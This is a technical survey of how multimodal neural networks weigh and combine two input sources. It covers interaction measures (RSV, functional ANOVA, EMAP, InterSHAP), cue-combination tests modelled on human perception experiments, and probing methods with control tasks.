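Kleinman and colleagues devised the measure to study *critical periods*, early stretches of training when a temporary disturbance does lasting damage. They cut each small photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset into a left and a right half, sent the halves through separate pathways, added the results and passed the sum through shared layers. This made the two sources equally informative, so any imbalance in the trained network had to come from the disturbance.

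In the first experiment, they blurred the right half of each image for the first epochs (passes through the training data) by shrinking the image from 32 to 8 pixels a side and enlarging it again. They then trained for 180 more epochs with sharp images. After ordinary training, units in the last layer had RSVs clustered around 0. When the blurring had lasted long enough, nearly all of these units responded only to the left half, even after the 180 sharp epochs. Accuracy also fell, and it fell further with longer blurring, but much less than the change in the units would suggest, because half an image is often enough to recognize the object.

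A second check supports the interpretation that the network was discarding input. The researchers repeated the experiment but blanked each pathway at random 10% of the time during training, so that the network would be used to a missing half. After a long deficit, the network could extract almost nothing about the class from the right half alone.

In the second disturbance, both halves stayed sharp but came from different photographs, and the label was taken from one of the two at random. After a long period of this *dissociation* followed by normal training, the units split into two groups, at +1 and −1, and accuracy again dropped only modestly.

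The only layer after these units is a linear classifier, so if every unit responds to just one half, each class score is a function of the left half plus a function of the right half. Such a network can still add up evidence from both halves, but it can't use information that only the two together reveal. This does little harm on photographs, but should do more on tasks that depend on how the inputs relate. Results on video fit this prediction, since motion is visible only across frames. When a transformer had to recognize one of 400 actions from two frames of a clip, training on unrelated frames for 20 of its 120 epochs lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%.

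When they first trained the same kind of transformer to reconstruct hidden patches of the two frames, a disturbance lasting 200 of the 800 epochs did little harm. Even without a disturbance, this model's units had a two-peaked RSV histogram, yet the model could fill in gaps in one frame from the other. So polarized units are weak evidence that a network has failed to relate its sources, particularly in the middle layers, because later layers can still combine the sources.

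Kleinman and colleagues explain this using linear networks. In a network with one layer of weights and uncorrelated inputs, the gradient for each source's weight depends only on that source, so removing A doesn't affect how the network learns B. A second layer changes this, even without a nonlinearity. The network then learns patterns that mix several sources, starting with the strongest, and learns each one fairly suddenly. In their example, a strong source and a weak one predict the same output, and removing the strong one keeps the network from learning the weak one during the early phase.

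This example shows how one source's absence can affect another, but the two-layer linear network eventually recovers. Lasting damage appears only in the nonlinear networks, and Kleinman and colleagues attribute it to those networks' more complicated loss landscape. The strong source also helps the weak one here, whereas it displaced the weak one in the blur experiment, so I would treat the example only as an account of entangled learning.

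### Main effects and interaction

RSV can't separate the sum from the product because each source variance lumps together two things: what a source does by itself and what it does only in concert with the other. *Functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance applied to a function) pulls them apart by writing the output as four terms:

$$f(a,b) = \mu + f_A(a) + f_B(b) + f_{AB}(a,b)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average output over all pairs. The main effect $f_A(a)$ is the average output for a given $a$ over all values of $b$, minus $\mu$, and $f_B(b)$ is the same for B. The remainder, $f_{AB}$, is the *interaction*, which no sum of a function of A and a function of B can reproduce.

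If A and B vary independently, the variances of the last three terms, $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_{AB}$, add up to the variance of the output. Dividing each by that total gives the *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The source variance due to A, averaged over $b$, is $V_A + V_{AB}$. An RSV built from the averaged variances is therefore

$$\frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B + 2V_{AB}}$$

The interaction cancels in the numerator, which is why RSV misses it. The table gives the split for five units with independent ±1 inputs.

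| Unit | A alone | B alone | Interaction | RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| $0.8a + 0.2b$ | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0.88 |
| $a + b$ | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| $a \times b$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| $\max(a,b)$ | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The three shares distinguish the last three rows, but they can't always show whether a unit pools or combines. A unit that computes $a + b$ pools if $a$ and $b$ are readings from two thermometers in one room, and combines if they are the prices of two items on a bill. The two cases differ only in how much the sources overlap, which is a property of the data and not of the function.

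### Removing the interaction

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, turned this decomposition into a test of performance. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), replaces a network's predictions with the closest ones that contain no interaction and measures how much accuracy falls. It works as follows for a test set of $N$ examples.

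1. Run the network on all $N^2$ pairings of an A input with a B input, and store the scores it gives each class.
2. For example $i$, average the scores of $a_i$ over every B input, and the scores of $b_i$ over every A input.
3. Add these two averages and subtract the average over the whole grid.
4. Measure the accuracy of the new scores on the $N$ real examples.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\hat f(a_i,b_i) = \frac1N\sum_j f(a_i,b_j) + \frac1N\sum_j f(a_j,b_i) - \frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(a_j,b_k)$$

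One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the last term, but the algorithm and the worked example correctly subtract it. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the network's scores in squared error over the grid. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of examples, from 250,000 for 500 examples to 100 million for 10,000, so for large test sets they recommend repeated random samples of about 500.

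Their worked example has three texts and three images. The real pairs lie on the diagonal, and a positive score means "yes".

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | **−1.3** | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | **3.0** | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | **0.7** | 0.57 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first pair, the projection gives −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8 in place of −1.3. For the other two, it gives 2.1 and 0.5. In Sobol terms, the text accounts for 56% of the variance in this grid, the image for 10% and the interaction for 34%. Removing the interaction changes none of the three answers, so a network can have a sizeable interaction that does not improve its accuracy.

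The projection reduces a network's accuracy on exclusive-or to chance. A network that outputs +1 when the bits differ and −1 when they match has an average of 0 in every row and column, so every projected score is 0.

When the sources are noisy copies, EMAP's projection loses nothing. On a logarithmic scale, each source's odds of 4 to 1 become 2 bits in favor of the value it shows, and the ideal log-odds are the sum of these contributions, which is +4, 0 or −4 bits. A network that computes this sum pools its sources without any interaction between them. The projection also preserves the copier, which uses only one source, so unchanged accuracy under EMAP doesn't show that a network uses both.

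The result depends on whether the output is expressed as log-odds or probabilities. Suppose Y is 1 in only 20% of cases. The log-odds are still a sum, with a constant added, but the probabilities are not additive. They are 0.8 when both sources show 1, 0.2 when they disagree and 0.015 when both show 0. This makes 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.015 equal to 0.415, whereas an additive function would give 0. The projection should therefore be applied to the scores before the network converts them to probabilities, as EMAP does.

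EMAP is also a lenient test. A network that outputs +1 only if both bits are 1, and −1 otherwise, needs both bits, but its projected scores keep the right sign on all four input pairs. Hessel and Lee note that additive functions can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two bits, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. But when they sampled more than 5 million random logical functions with three bits per source, they found none that an additive function fitted perfectly.

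### What the projection found

The table shows some of Hessel and Lee's results from 2020. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which uses F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses.

| Task | Full network | After projection | Constant or random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, needs interaction | 99.0 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| VQA 2.0, questions about photographs | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
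| GQA, questions about photographs | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets with pictures | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| Relation between a tweet's text and picture | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |

The first three tasks were designed so that neither source is enough on its own, and the projection greatly reduced performance on them. On the two question sets, LXMERT's performance fell to roughly that of networks that read only the question.

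The last two belong to a group of seven tasks built from social media posts, and on six of those the projection barely lowered performance. On the sentiment task, the best additive linear model reached 76.1%, nearly five points below the best interactive model. The projection kept all but 0.2 points of that gain, so most of it must have come from better use of each source separately, rather than from relating text to image, which is the usual inference from such a gap. An additive model can make this kind of gain because it can be arbitrarily nonlinear within each source.

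Even on the exception, the text–picture relation, the projected and original networks agreed on 85.5% of examples, while retraining the same network from a different random start gave only 75.5% agreement. Hessel and Lee claim nothing about the tasks themselves, since better models or more data might reveal interactions that the networks of 2020 missed.

EMAP uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show where in the network the sources interact. *Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution* (2026), which studies the recognition of facial expressions from video and sound, instead changes the routing rule within one fusion module while keeping the number of parameters fixed.

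### A cheaper relative

Several papers from 2026 use InterSHAP, which needs four evaluations per example, whereas EMAP needs a whole grid of them. InterSHAP computes the same interaction contrast as the ablation tests, but on the network's output for each example instead of on its accuracy, and reports the interaction as a share of all contributions. It sums absolute values rather than variances, so its percentages are not Sobol indices.

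Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, applied InterSHAP to networks that predict the survival of 575 brain-tumor patients from tissue images and gene activity. The interaction share was between 3.0 and 4.8% in all four designs, and was 3.7% even in the one that multiplies the two sources together. The three best designs ranked pairs of patients correctly about 81 to 82% of the time, against 64% for the simplest, but their interaction shares were no higher. Swift and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from adding up separate signals. They can't say whether the biology is additive or only looked additive because the two encoders were trained separately.

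They measured the logarithm of the predicted risk, because exponentiating it would create interactions that the network never learned. Their controls gave the expected results, with an interaction share of 99.7% on an exclusive-or task and zero for a sum of two separate predictions. However, the printed formulas would not produce the 99.7%, because each main effect already contains half of the contrast, which would give a pure interaction a share of only one third. The code presumably subtracts that half before calculating the shares.

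Comparing shares across papers is also risky because papers calculate them differently. Swift and colleagues take absolute values for each patient and then sum. *MSCR* (2026), which proposes a training method for balancing sources, averages over examples first, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. Comparisons within one paper are safer. In *InfMasking* (2026), another training method raised the share from 0.25% to 8.91% on the meme dataset MUTE and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another, MAMI. Even a clear rise shows only that the output depends more on the pair, which may or may not help. *MSCR* also counts the examples that the joint network gets right when the single-source predictors fail, which is a useful cross-check.

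### Pairs that never occur

All these methods pair inputs that don't belong together. With 500 examples, EMAP uses 250,000 pairs, of which only 500, or 0.2%, are real. The additive function it finds is therefore closest to the network mainly on mismatched pairs. In visual question answering, a question about the color of a cat is paired with hundreds of pictures that don't contain one, and the network wasn't trained to give sensible answers for such pairs.

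When the two inputs are exact copies, the copier, the averager and a third network that outputs $\max(a,b)$ give identical outputs on every pair that occurs. Over the full grid, which includes pairs that never occur, the interaction share is 0% for the first two and 33% for the third. Someone who cares only about behavior on real data could fairly call that 33% an artifact.

But one sensor may fail even if the sensors have always agreed, and then an engineer needs to know how the network treats mismatched pairs.

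Drawing each source conditionally on the other keeps the pairs realistic, but it can give credit to a source the network ignores. The copier never reads B, but when the two sources are exact copies, its average output given $b$ is $b$, so the conditional version credits B with 100% of the variance. When the sources are noisy copies with a correlation of 0.36, B still gets 0.36², or 13%. The marginal version correctly gives B zero in both cases. Hessel and Lee prefer the marginal version, following the statisticians Friedman and Hooker.

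A better solution, where the task allows it, is to choose mismatched pairs that make sense. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, did this for models that take images, sound and text. They picked two music clips that share a question about the sound, such as whether a cello is playing, but have different answers. Crossing the two images with the two soundtracks gives four combinations. A cello on screen while a trumpet plays is unusual but possible, and the question still has a right answer because it is about the sound.

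For each combination, Ma and Lin recorded the *margin*, the log-probability of one clip's answer minus that of the other's. The effect of the image is the average change in the margin when the image is swapped, and the effect of the sound is the average change when the soundtrack is swapped. The image should have no effect on questions about sound, but in Qwen2.5-Omni, swapping the image moved the margin by 1.68 and swapping the sound moved it by 1.64. The interaction was −0.48, smaller in magnitude than either effect, so the model was mostly adding up evidence from both sources, including the image, which it should have ignored. On questions about the picture, the image effect was 5.01 and the sound effect 1.57, so the method does not always produce near-equal effects. When they assigned clips to questions at random, both effects centered on zero, so the strangeness of the pairs alone is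 unlikely to explain the original effects.

They also trained a related model on such combinations, each labeled by its sound. On held-out questions, the average image effect fell from 1.05 to about 0.07. This training is another way to answer the objection, since it makes mismatched pairs familiar, but the result describes the retrained model, not the original.

Familiarity also complicates the critical-period experiments. To compute RSV, Kleinman and colleagues pair the left half of one photograph with the right halves of others. A normally trained network has never received such pictures, while a network that went through dissociation trained only on them in its first epochs. Part of the difference between their histograms could therefore come from how each network handles mismatched halves. The blur experiment doesn't have this problem, because both of its networks trained only on matching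 halves.

The measured interaction share also depends on what replaces a missing source. For one of their networks, Swift and colleagues measured a share of 3.03% when they replaced the source with its average and 3.51% when they shuffled it. The share was 12.13% when they used zeros, which were far from anything the network had received in training.

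## Making a source less reliable to tell averaging from selection

Removing a source shows whether a network's output depends on it, but not whether the network gives it a sensible amount of influence. To test that, an experimenter can keep both sources and make one less reliable in steps, for instance by blurring an image more each time. A network that pools should gradually shift weight to the other source.

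Psychologists developed this method to study perception. Ernst and Banks (2002) had people judge the height of an object by sight, by touch and by both at once, and added different amounts of noise to what people saw. *The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration* describes the general procedure. The experimenter measures how precise each sense is alone, predicts how much weight each would get in an ideal combination and how precise that combination would be, and compares both predictions with what people do. To measure the weights, the experimenter has to make the two senses disagree by too little for anyone to notice.

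### The ideal weights

Suppose two thermometers in one room have independent errors that average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. Give A's reading the weight $w$ and B's the weight $1-w$. The variance of the weighted average is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_B^2$$

It is smallest where its derivative, $2w\sigma_A^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_B^2$, equals zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}, \qquad V_{\min} = \frac{\sigma_A^2\,\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

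Each source's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. If source A has a standard deviation of 1 degree and source B has one of 2 degrees, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average has a variance of 0.8. Using A alone gives a variance of 1. Averaging the two equally gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than ignoring B.

The table adds a network that reports A on a random 80% of trials and B on the rest. The third column shows how much the answers vary around their mean when B reads 5 degrees higher than A. The last column shows the weight on B after someone replaces B with a better thermometer, one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

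| Rule | Weight on B | Error variance | Variance of answers, 5-degree conflict | Weight on a better B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal pooling | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal averaging | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Better source only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random switching | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 0.8 if the odds adapt |

Randomly switching between sources in proportion to their ideal weights gives the same average answer, and so the same measured weight, as ideal pooling, but the answers vary more. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, shows that this switching has exactly twice the ideal variance when the sources agree on average. When they disagree, the answers also form two clusters. *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements* uses both the extra variance and the clusters in its model of people who count flashes or beeps.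 *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* fitted each participant's probability of switching and found averages of about 0.2 in both datasets, so most answers probably came from combining the sources.

Picking the better source is harder to rule out, because pooling helps much only when the sources are about equally good. Compared with using the better source alone, pooling cuts the standard deviation by 29% when the sources are equally noisy, by 11% when one is twice as noisy as the other, and by 3% when one is four times as noisy. In Ernst and Banks's data, Scarfe found that the two rules made clearly different predictions at only one of the four noise levels. That comparison uses data from four observers and includes no significance test.

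### Why an average preference is not enough

A network that gives source B a weight of 0.2 at one level of reliability may be pooling ideally, or it may give B that weight regardless of quality. Telling the two apart requires changing B's quality and measuring the weight again.

But a network that selects one source can also show a preference that shifts smoothly with quality. Suppose a text favors one answer with log-odds of 3 and an image favors another with log-odds of 2. A network that adds the evidence prefers the text's answer by 3 − 2 = 1, while one that follows the source with stronger evidence prefers it by 3. The two networks would choose the same answer on every example, because the sum of two numbers with opposite signs has the sign of the one with the larger magnitude. Across a varied test set, the share of examples on which they follow the text would therefore be the same, and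 it would rise smoothly as the image got blurrier.

The two networks differ in the strength of their preference. If blur reduces the image's log-odds from 2 to 0, the adding network's preference rises from 1 to 3, while the selecting network's stays at 3. An experimenter therefore has to degrade the *weaker* source and record log-odds as well as answers.

### Error when the sources agree

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested the prediction about error. Their benchmark, BayesBench, has four estimation tasks: the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three come as text, an image or both. They evaluated nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick.

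The efficiency score divides the error of a reference combination by the model's error with both inputs, so a score above 1 means the model had a smaller error than the reference. Ma and colleagues average over two references. One weights each source by the inverse variance of the model's answers. If a model always gives the same answer to an image, that variance is zero and the image gets all the weight. The other reference is better because it uses the true values to correct each source's systematic errors and allows for correlation between the sources' errors.

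GPT-5 Mini was accurate but scored poorly on efficiency. Compared with a guesser who always names the middle of the range, its error on the path task was 1% as large from text alone and 20% as large from the image alone, which was the best image result of the nine models. The ideal weight on the image is then 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%. The image still shifted the model's answers away from the text. Ma and colleagues describe this as a failure to integrate visual cues efficiently; here, that means the model used the image too much. An ablation test would only have shown that the answers depend on both sources.

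Ma and colleagues could not switch off GPT-5 Mini's reasoning, and they attribute its near-perfect text result to that reasoning. If the model reasons less when a picture is present, its text-only error is the wrong benchmark for the joint condition.

Llama-4 Maverick had the opposite result, with a lower error than the reference combination. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model combines the sources nonlinearly. The picture may also help the model read the text version of the same stimulus, which consists of typed characters in two of the tasks. The reference combination can't account for such help because it uses the single-source answers unchanged.

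BayesBench also has a consistency score, which measures whether a model relies more on its prior expectation when it should. Ma and colleagues model each answer as a weighted average of the stimulus and a prior expectation, such as the middle of the recent range. They make five changes that should increase the weight on the expectation, including blurring the images, warning the model about noise and giving it a longer history. The model gains a point each time the weight rises and loses one each time it falls, for a maximum of 15 over three tasks. GPT-5 Mini's task scores add up to 11.9, the highest of the nine models. So a model can respond sensibly to uncertainty about one stimulus and still weigh text against image poorly.

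### Weights when the sources disagree

In BayesBench, both inputs describe the same stimulus. Xie and Alanwar made them conflict in the ruler task, where models often copied the midpoint of the interval in the text. They varied the image over six levels, from a sharp marker to a wide smear with pixel noise, and the sentence over six, from an exact position to an interval half the length of the line. For each of the six models, they ran 200 single-source trials per level to measure the model's errors and 250 trials for each of the 36 combinations of image and sentence levels.

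They estimated the weights by regression over disagreements of different sizes in both directions. This matters because a systematic error can hide a source's influence. With the two thermometers, if someone raises B's readings by 1 degree and A reads 0.25 degrees too low, the pooled answer doesn't change, as Scarfe's formula for this case predicts. A constant error like this doesn't affect the slope of a regression.

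The models' mean weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Xie and Alanwar also measured how steeply each model's weight rose with the ideal weight, where 1 is full adjustment. Under the formula above, the slopes ran from 0.23 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.99 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B. That formula suits bell-shaped errors, but a stated interval implies that the true value lies inside it and is equally likely to be anywhere in it. When the ideal observer treats the interval this way, the slopes fall to between 0.11 and 0.82, so all six models adjusted in the right direction but not enough.

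When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler's markings, which made the image much harder to read, five models gave the image a mean weight of 0.00 to 0.07, while the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. These models had nearly stopped using a poor source that still carried some information. Qwen3-VL-32B instead relied heavily on a precise image, giving it a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated the position exactly.

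These weights don't prove pooling, because copying the midpoint on some trials and reading the image on others can also produce intermediate weights and upward slopes. But some of the copying is sensible, because the sentence gave an exact value in a sixth of the combinations.

### Adding up evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested whether models add sources together or select one. They collected 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. In one example, the image shows Fischer skis and the passage says the brand is Rossignol. They blurred each image at six levels and replaced between 0 and 100% of each passage's words, also at six levels, to make a 6 by 6 grid of conditions.

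For each version, they measured how strongly the model preferred the text's answer to the image's, as log-odds. They took this measurement with the question alone ($\pi_0$), with the text added ($s_T$), with the image added ($s_V$) and with both added ($s_J$). The evidence from the text is the change it makes to the starting preference, $e_T = s_T - \pi_0$, and likewise $e_V = s_V - \pi_0$ for the image. Their model predicts the joint preference as

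$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

If both weights are 1, the model adds the evidence as an ideal observer would if the sources were independent. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights only on the 11 grid cells where at most one source was degraded. They then tested the predictions on new examples from the 25 cells where both were degraded.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the joint log-odds that each rule explains, averaged over the three datasets. The last two columns give the text's weight and its evidence on undamaged inputs, each relative to the image's and shown as a range across datasets.

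| Model | Surer source only | Sum, weights of 1 | Sum, fitted weights | $\beta_T/\beta_V$ | Text evidence / image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The fitted sum beats following the surer source by 0.22 to 0.35, and Barua and colleagues conclude that the models blend. The comparison is less fair than it looks, since the sum has two adjustable weights and the selection rule has none. With weights of 1, the sum has no adjustable parts either, and its lead shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.11. (For the larger Qwen3.5-9B it is 0.23.)

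A fitted sum can also fit the output well when the network is selecting. Suppose the log-odds from text and image point in opposite directions, with strengths that vary independently and uniformly between zero and the same maximum. A network that always follows the source with the stronger log-odds is a pure selector, yet the best-fitting sum explains 75% of the variation in its output, which is within the range of the table.

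Barua and colleagues report better evidence in an appendix, where they trained a random forest on the same measurements. This method is flexible enough to learn to pick the larger of two numbers. With all 36 cells represented in training, it improved on the fitted sum by at most 0.015 in $R^2$ and did worse for two of the four models. If the models generally followed the surer source, the forest should have clearly outperformed the sum. Adding a term for the interaction between text and image also improved the fit by almost nothing, which agrees with the earlier point that pooling independent evidence needs no interaction in log-odds.

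The weights also predicted results under other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out growing shares of the pixels and made the passages progressively vaguer, so that "Rossignol" became a partly legible name, then an unnamed French brand, and finally disappeared. Weights from the blur and word-noise grid predicted the new results about as well as weights fitted to the new grid, with $R^2$ at most 0.021 lower. Across seven models and three datasets, refitting changed the ratio of the two weights by less than 10%.

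### Blind faith or stronger evidence

The passages for two of those three datasets came from *Words or Vision*, by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), who had interpreted the results differently. They asked ten models questions about images, each accompanied by a passage that was correct, misleading or irrelevant. When a model's image-only and text-only answers differed, they measured how often it kept the text-only answer rather than the image-only one. With misleading passages about photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text 86% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. They called this "blind faith in text".

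Barua and colleagues argue that models often favor the text because it is stronger evidence. The passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the image's answer from pixels. On undamaged inputs, the text's evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's across all models and datasets. Qwen3.5-4B gives text only about 60% of the weight it gives images. On the street scenes, however, the text's evidence is 2.9 times as strong, so the text still contributes almost twice as much to the answer. On documents, where the ratio is 1.4, the two contributions are about equal and the model leans toward the image.

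This explains how a model can follow the text without overweighting it, but I doubt it explains all of Deng and colleagues' results. GPT-4o and Molmo-7B-D answered about equally well from the photographs alone (78 and 76%), and with only the misleading passages, their accuracy fell to 18 and 19%. When the two sources conflicted, GPT-4o followed the text 27% of the time and Molmo 59%. Accuracy is a crude measure of evidence strength, but such a large gap suggests that the two models also weigh the sources differently. Deng and colleagues had warned the models that the text might be wrong, and the warning may have affected GPT-4o more.

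The order of the inputs also matters. Phi3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image, even though the content was the same. Barua and colleagues always put the image first, so their weights may not apply when the text comes first.

If a model believes any sentence it reads, the text-only measurement will show a large $e_T$, and the formula will count this blind trust as strong evidence rather than as a bias toward text. Separating the two would require checking whether $e_T$ is larger than the passage's actual reliability justifies, but these passages were written to mislead and have no natural reliability to check against.

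### Shared errors, confidence and conflict

The inverse-variance formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If the two thermometers stand beside the same radiator, their errors may have a correlation of 0.5. The ideal weights then change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 1 and 0, because including B no longer reduces the variance. The old weights would give a variance of 1.12, compared with 1 for A alone. A network that discards B would therefore be weighting the sources correctly, but a test that assumed independence would give it a lower score.

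Adding log-odds has the same weakness. If two sources are exact copies, each with log-odds of 3, the correct total is 3. A network that follows either source would get this right, while one that adds them would get 6 and be overconfident. Barua and colleagues' examples can't reveal this mistake, because the image and the text always support different answers.

The fitted weights also depend on how well the model's confidence is calibrated. If a model is twice as confident as it should be when it reads text alone, but its joint answers stay the same, $e_T$ doubles and the fitted $\beta_T$ halves. The product $\beta_T e_T$ doesn't change, but the low weight would look like distrust of text. This could partly explain the finding that Qwen3.5-4B weights images more heavily.

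Log-odds can be unreliable in other ways. Gemma3 often gave almost no probability to either candidate answer because of details such as capitalization, and Barua and colleagues had to start its reply with "The answer is" to get usable values. When they let the models reason before choosing, 75 to 82% of the choices that didn't change when the answer labels were swapped agreed with the measured preference. Xie and Alanwar ran a test that combined a model's expectation of an object's color with a recolored photograph. The Bayesian prediction was off by up to 0.32 in probability even for objects with no typical color, where the expectation should not matter, so they abandoned the comparison with an ideal observer.

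Finally, a conflict between sources may change the behavior it is used to measure. People stop merging two signals when they infer that the signals have different causes, so Scarfe cites advice to keep discrepancies close to the smallest noticeable difference. Small discrepancies are impossible when the answer is a category, such as whether a ski is a Fischer or a Rossignol. In Xie and Alanwar's ruler task, the image's value fell outside the stated interval on 39% of the conflict trials.

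A network in such a conflict may follow neither source. When Xie and Alanwar gave the robot policy π0.5 an instruction for a different object in LIBERO-Object, it carried out the new instruction in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Deng and colleagues' preference ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Misleading passages lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs by 35 points, more than its 29% text preference can explain, so some of the new wrong answers must have matched neither the image nor the text.

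## Finding what a layer holds and whether the network uses it

Changing a network's inputs can show that its answer depends on an image, but not where in the network the image's contribution enters or disappears. To find where, researchers use probes, which recover quantities from a layer's activations, and then change the layers themselves.

### Probing a fused layer

The obvious probe for a fused representation, one that predicts the target, can't show which source supplied the answer. When A and B are exact copies, the probe scores 100% whether the layer holds only A, only B or their mean. When they are noisy copies, it scores 80% in all three cases.

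Three probes give more information. One predicts something that only input A reveals, one predicts something that only input B reveals, and one predicts something that requires both. For a vision-language model, where A is the image and B is the text, the first could predict the color of an object that the question never mentions, the second could predict which of two paraphrases the user typed, and the third could predict whether the image contains the object named in the question. A few thousand examples, split into training and test sets, are usually enough for each probe.

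When sources are correlated, a probe can score well for a source that the layer doesn't hold. The noisy copies A and B agree 68% of the time, so a probe for A is 68% accurate on a layer that holds only B. Scoring the same probe only on examples where A and B differ reveals that A is missing, because accuracy drops to 0%.

In a transformer, the position of the probe matters too. If a probe recovers an image-only quantity at the positions of the question's words, this shows that attention has carried it there. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, probed for the instruction at the positions of its own words. In models that put the image first and let each token attend only to earlier ones, the image positions can't hold any information about the question.

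### Untrained networks and random labels

A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, as with the untrained spectrogram branch in Khan and colleagues' heart-sound model. Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) trained probes on an untrained AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The probes recovered the color of a drawn object perfectly from the last convolutional layer. For large letters built out of small ones, they recovered the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. The useful figure is therefore the gain in probe accuracy over an untrained copy of the same network, which can be negative.

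The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The table shows their results on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

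| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one. So its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes than the linear probe's. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

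For two sources, A and B, the equivalent control assigns each value of A a random label that stays the same whatever B is. If a dataset contains 500 products with many questions about each, a probe that can learn random labels for the products could also have memorized which products are red. Testing the probe on products that were not in its training data rules out this kind of memorization.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own training, because a layer that clearly encodes word identity makes any word-to-tag table easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on random tags for a method that looked highly selective by other tests. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode the control task because its tags are random.

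Random labels also have to be learnable for this purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, describes a control task as random labels for inputs, but doesn't mention that each word keeps the same label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between sequences and finds control accuracy within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline on a parity task. Almost any probe would pass that check on new data, however much it could memorize, so it mainly guards against leaks.

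Shuffling labels is more useful when it preserves a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning work when patched into a model. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it. With two sources, A and B, one can shuffle the labels for B's quantity among examples that share the same A, so that any remaining accuracy comes from A.

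### Information a probe can use

Mutual information can't distinguish a layer that presents an answer plainly from one that scrambles it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages, which carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text. Unlimited computation could decode them, but nobody without the key can use that information.

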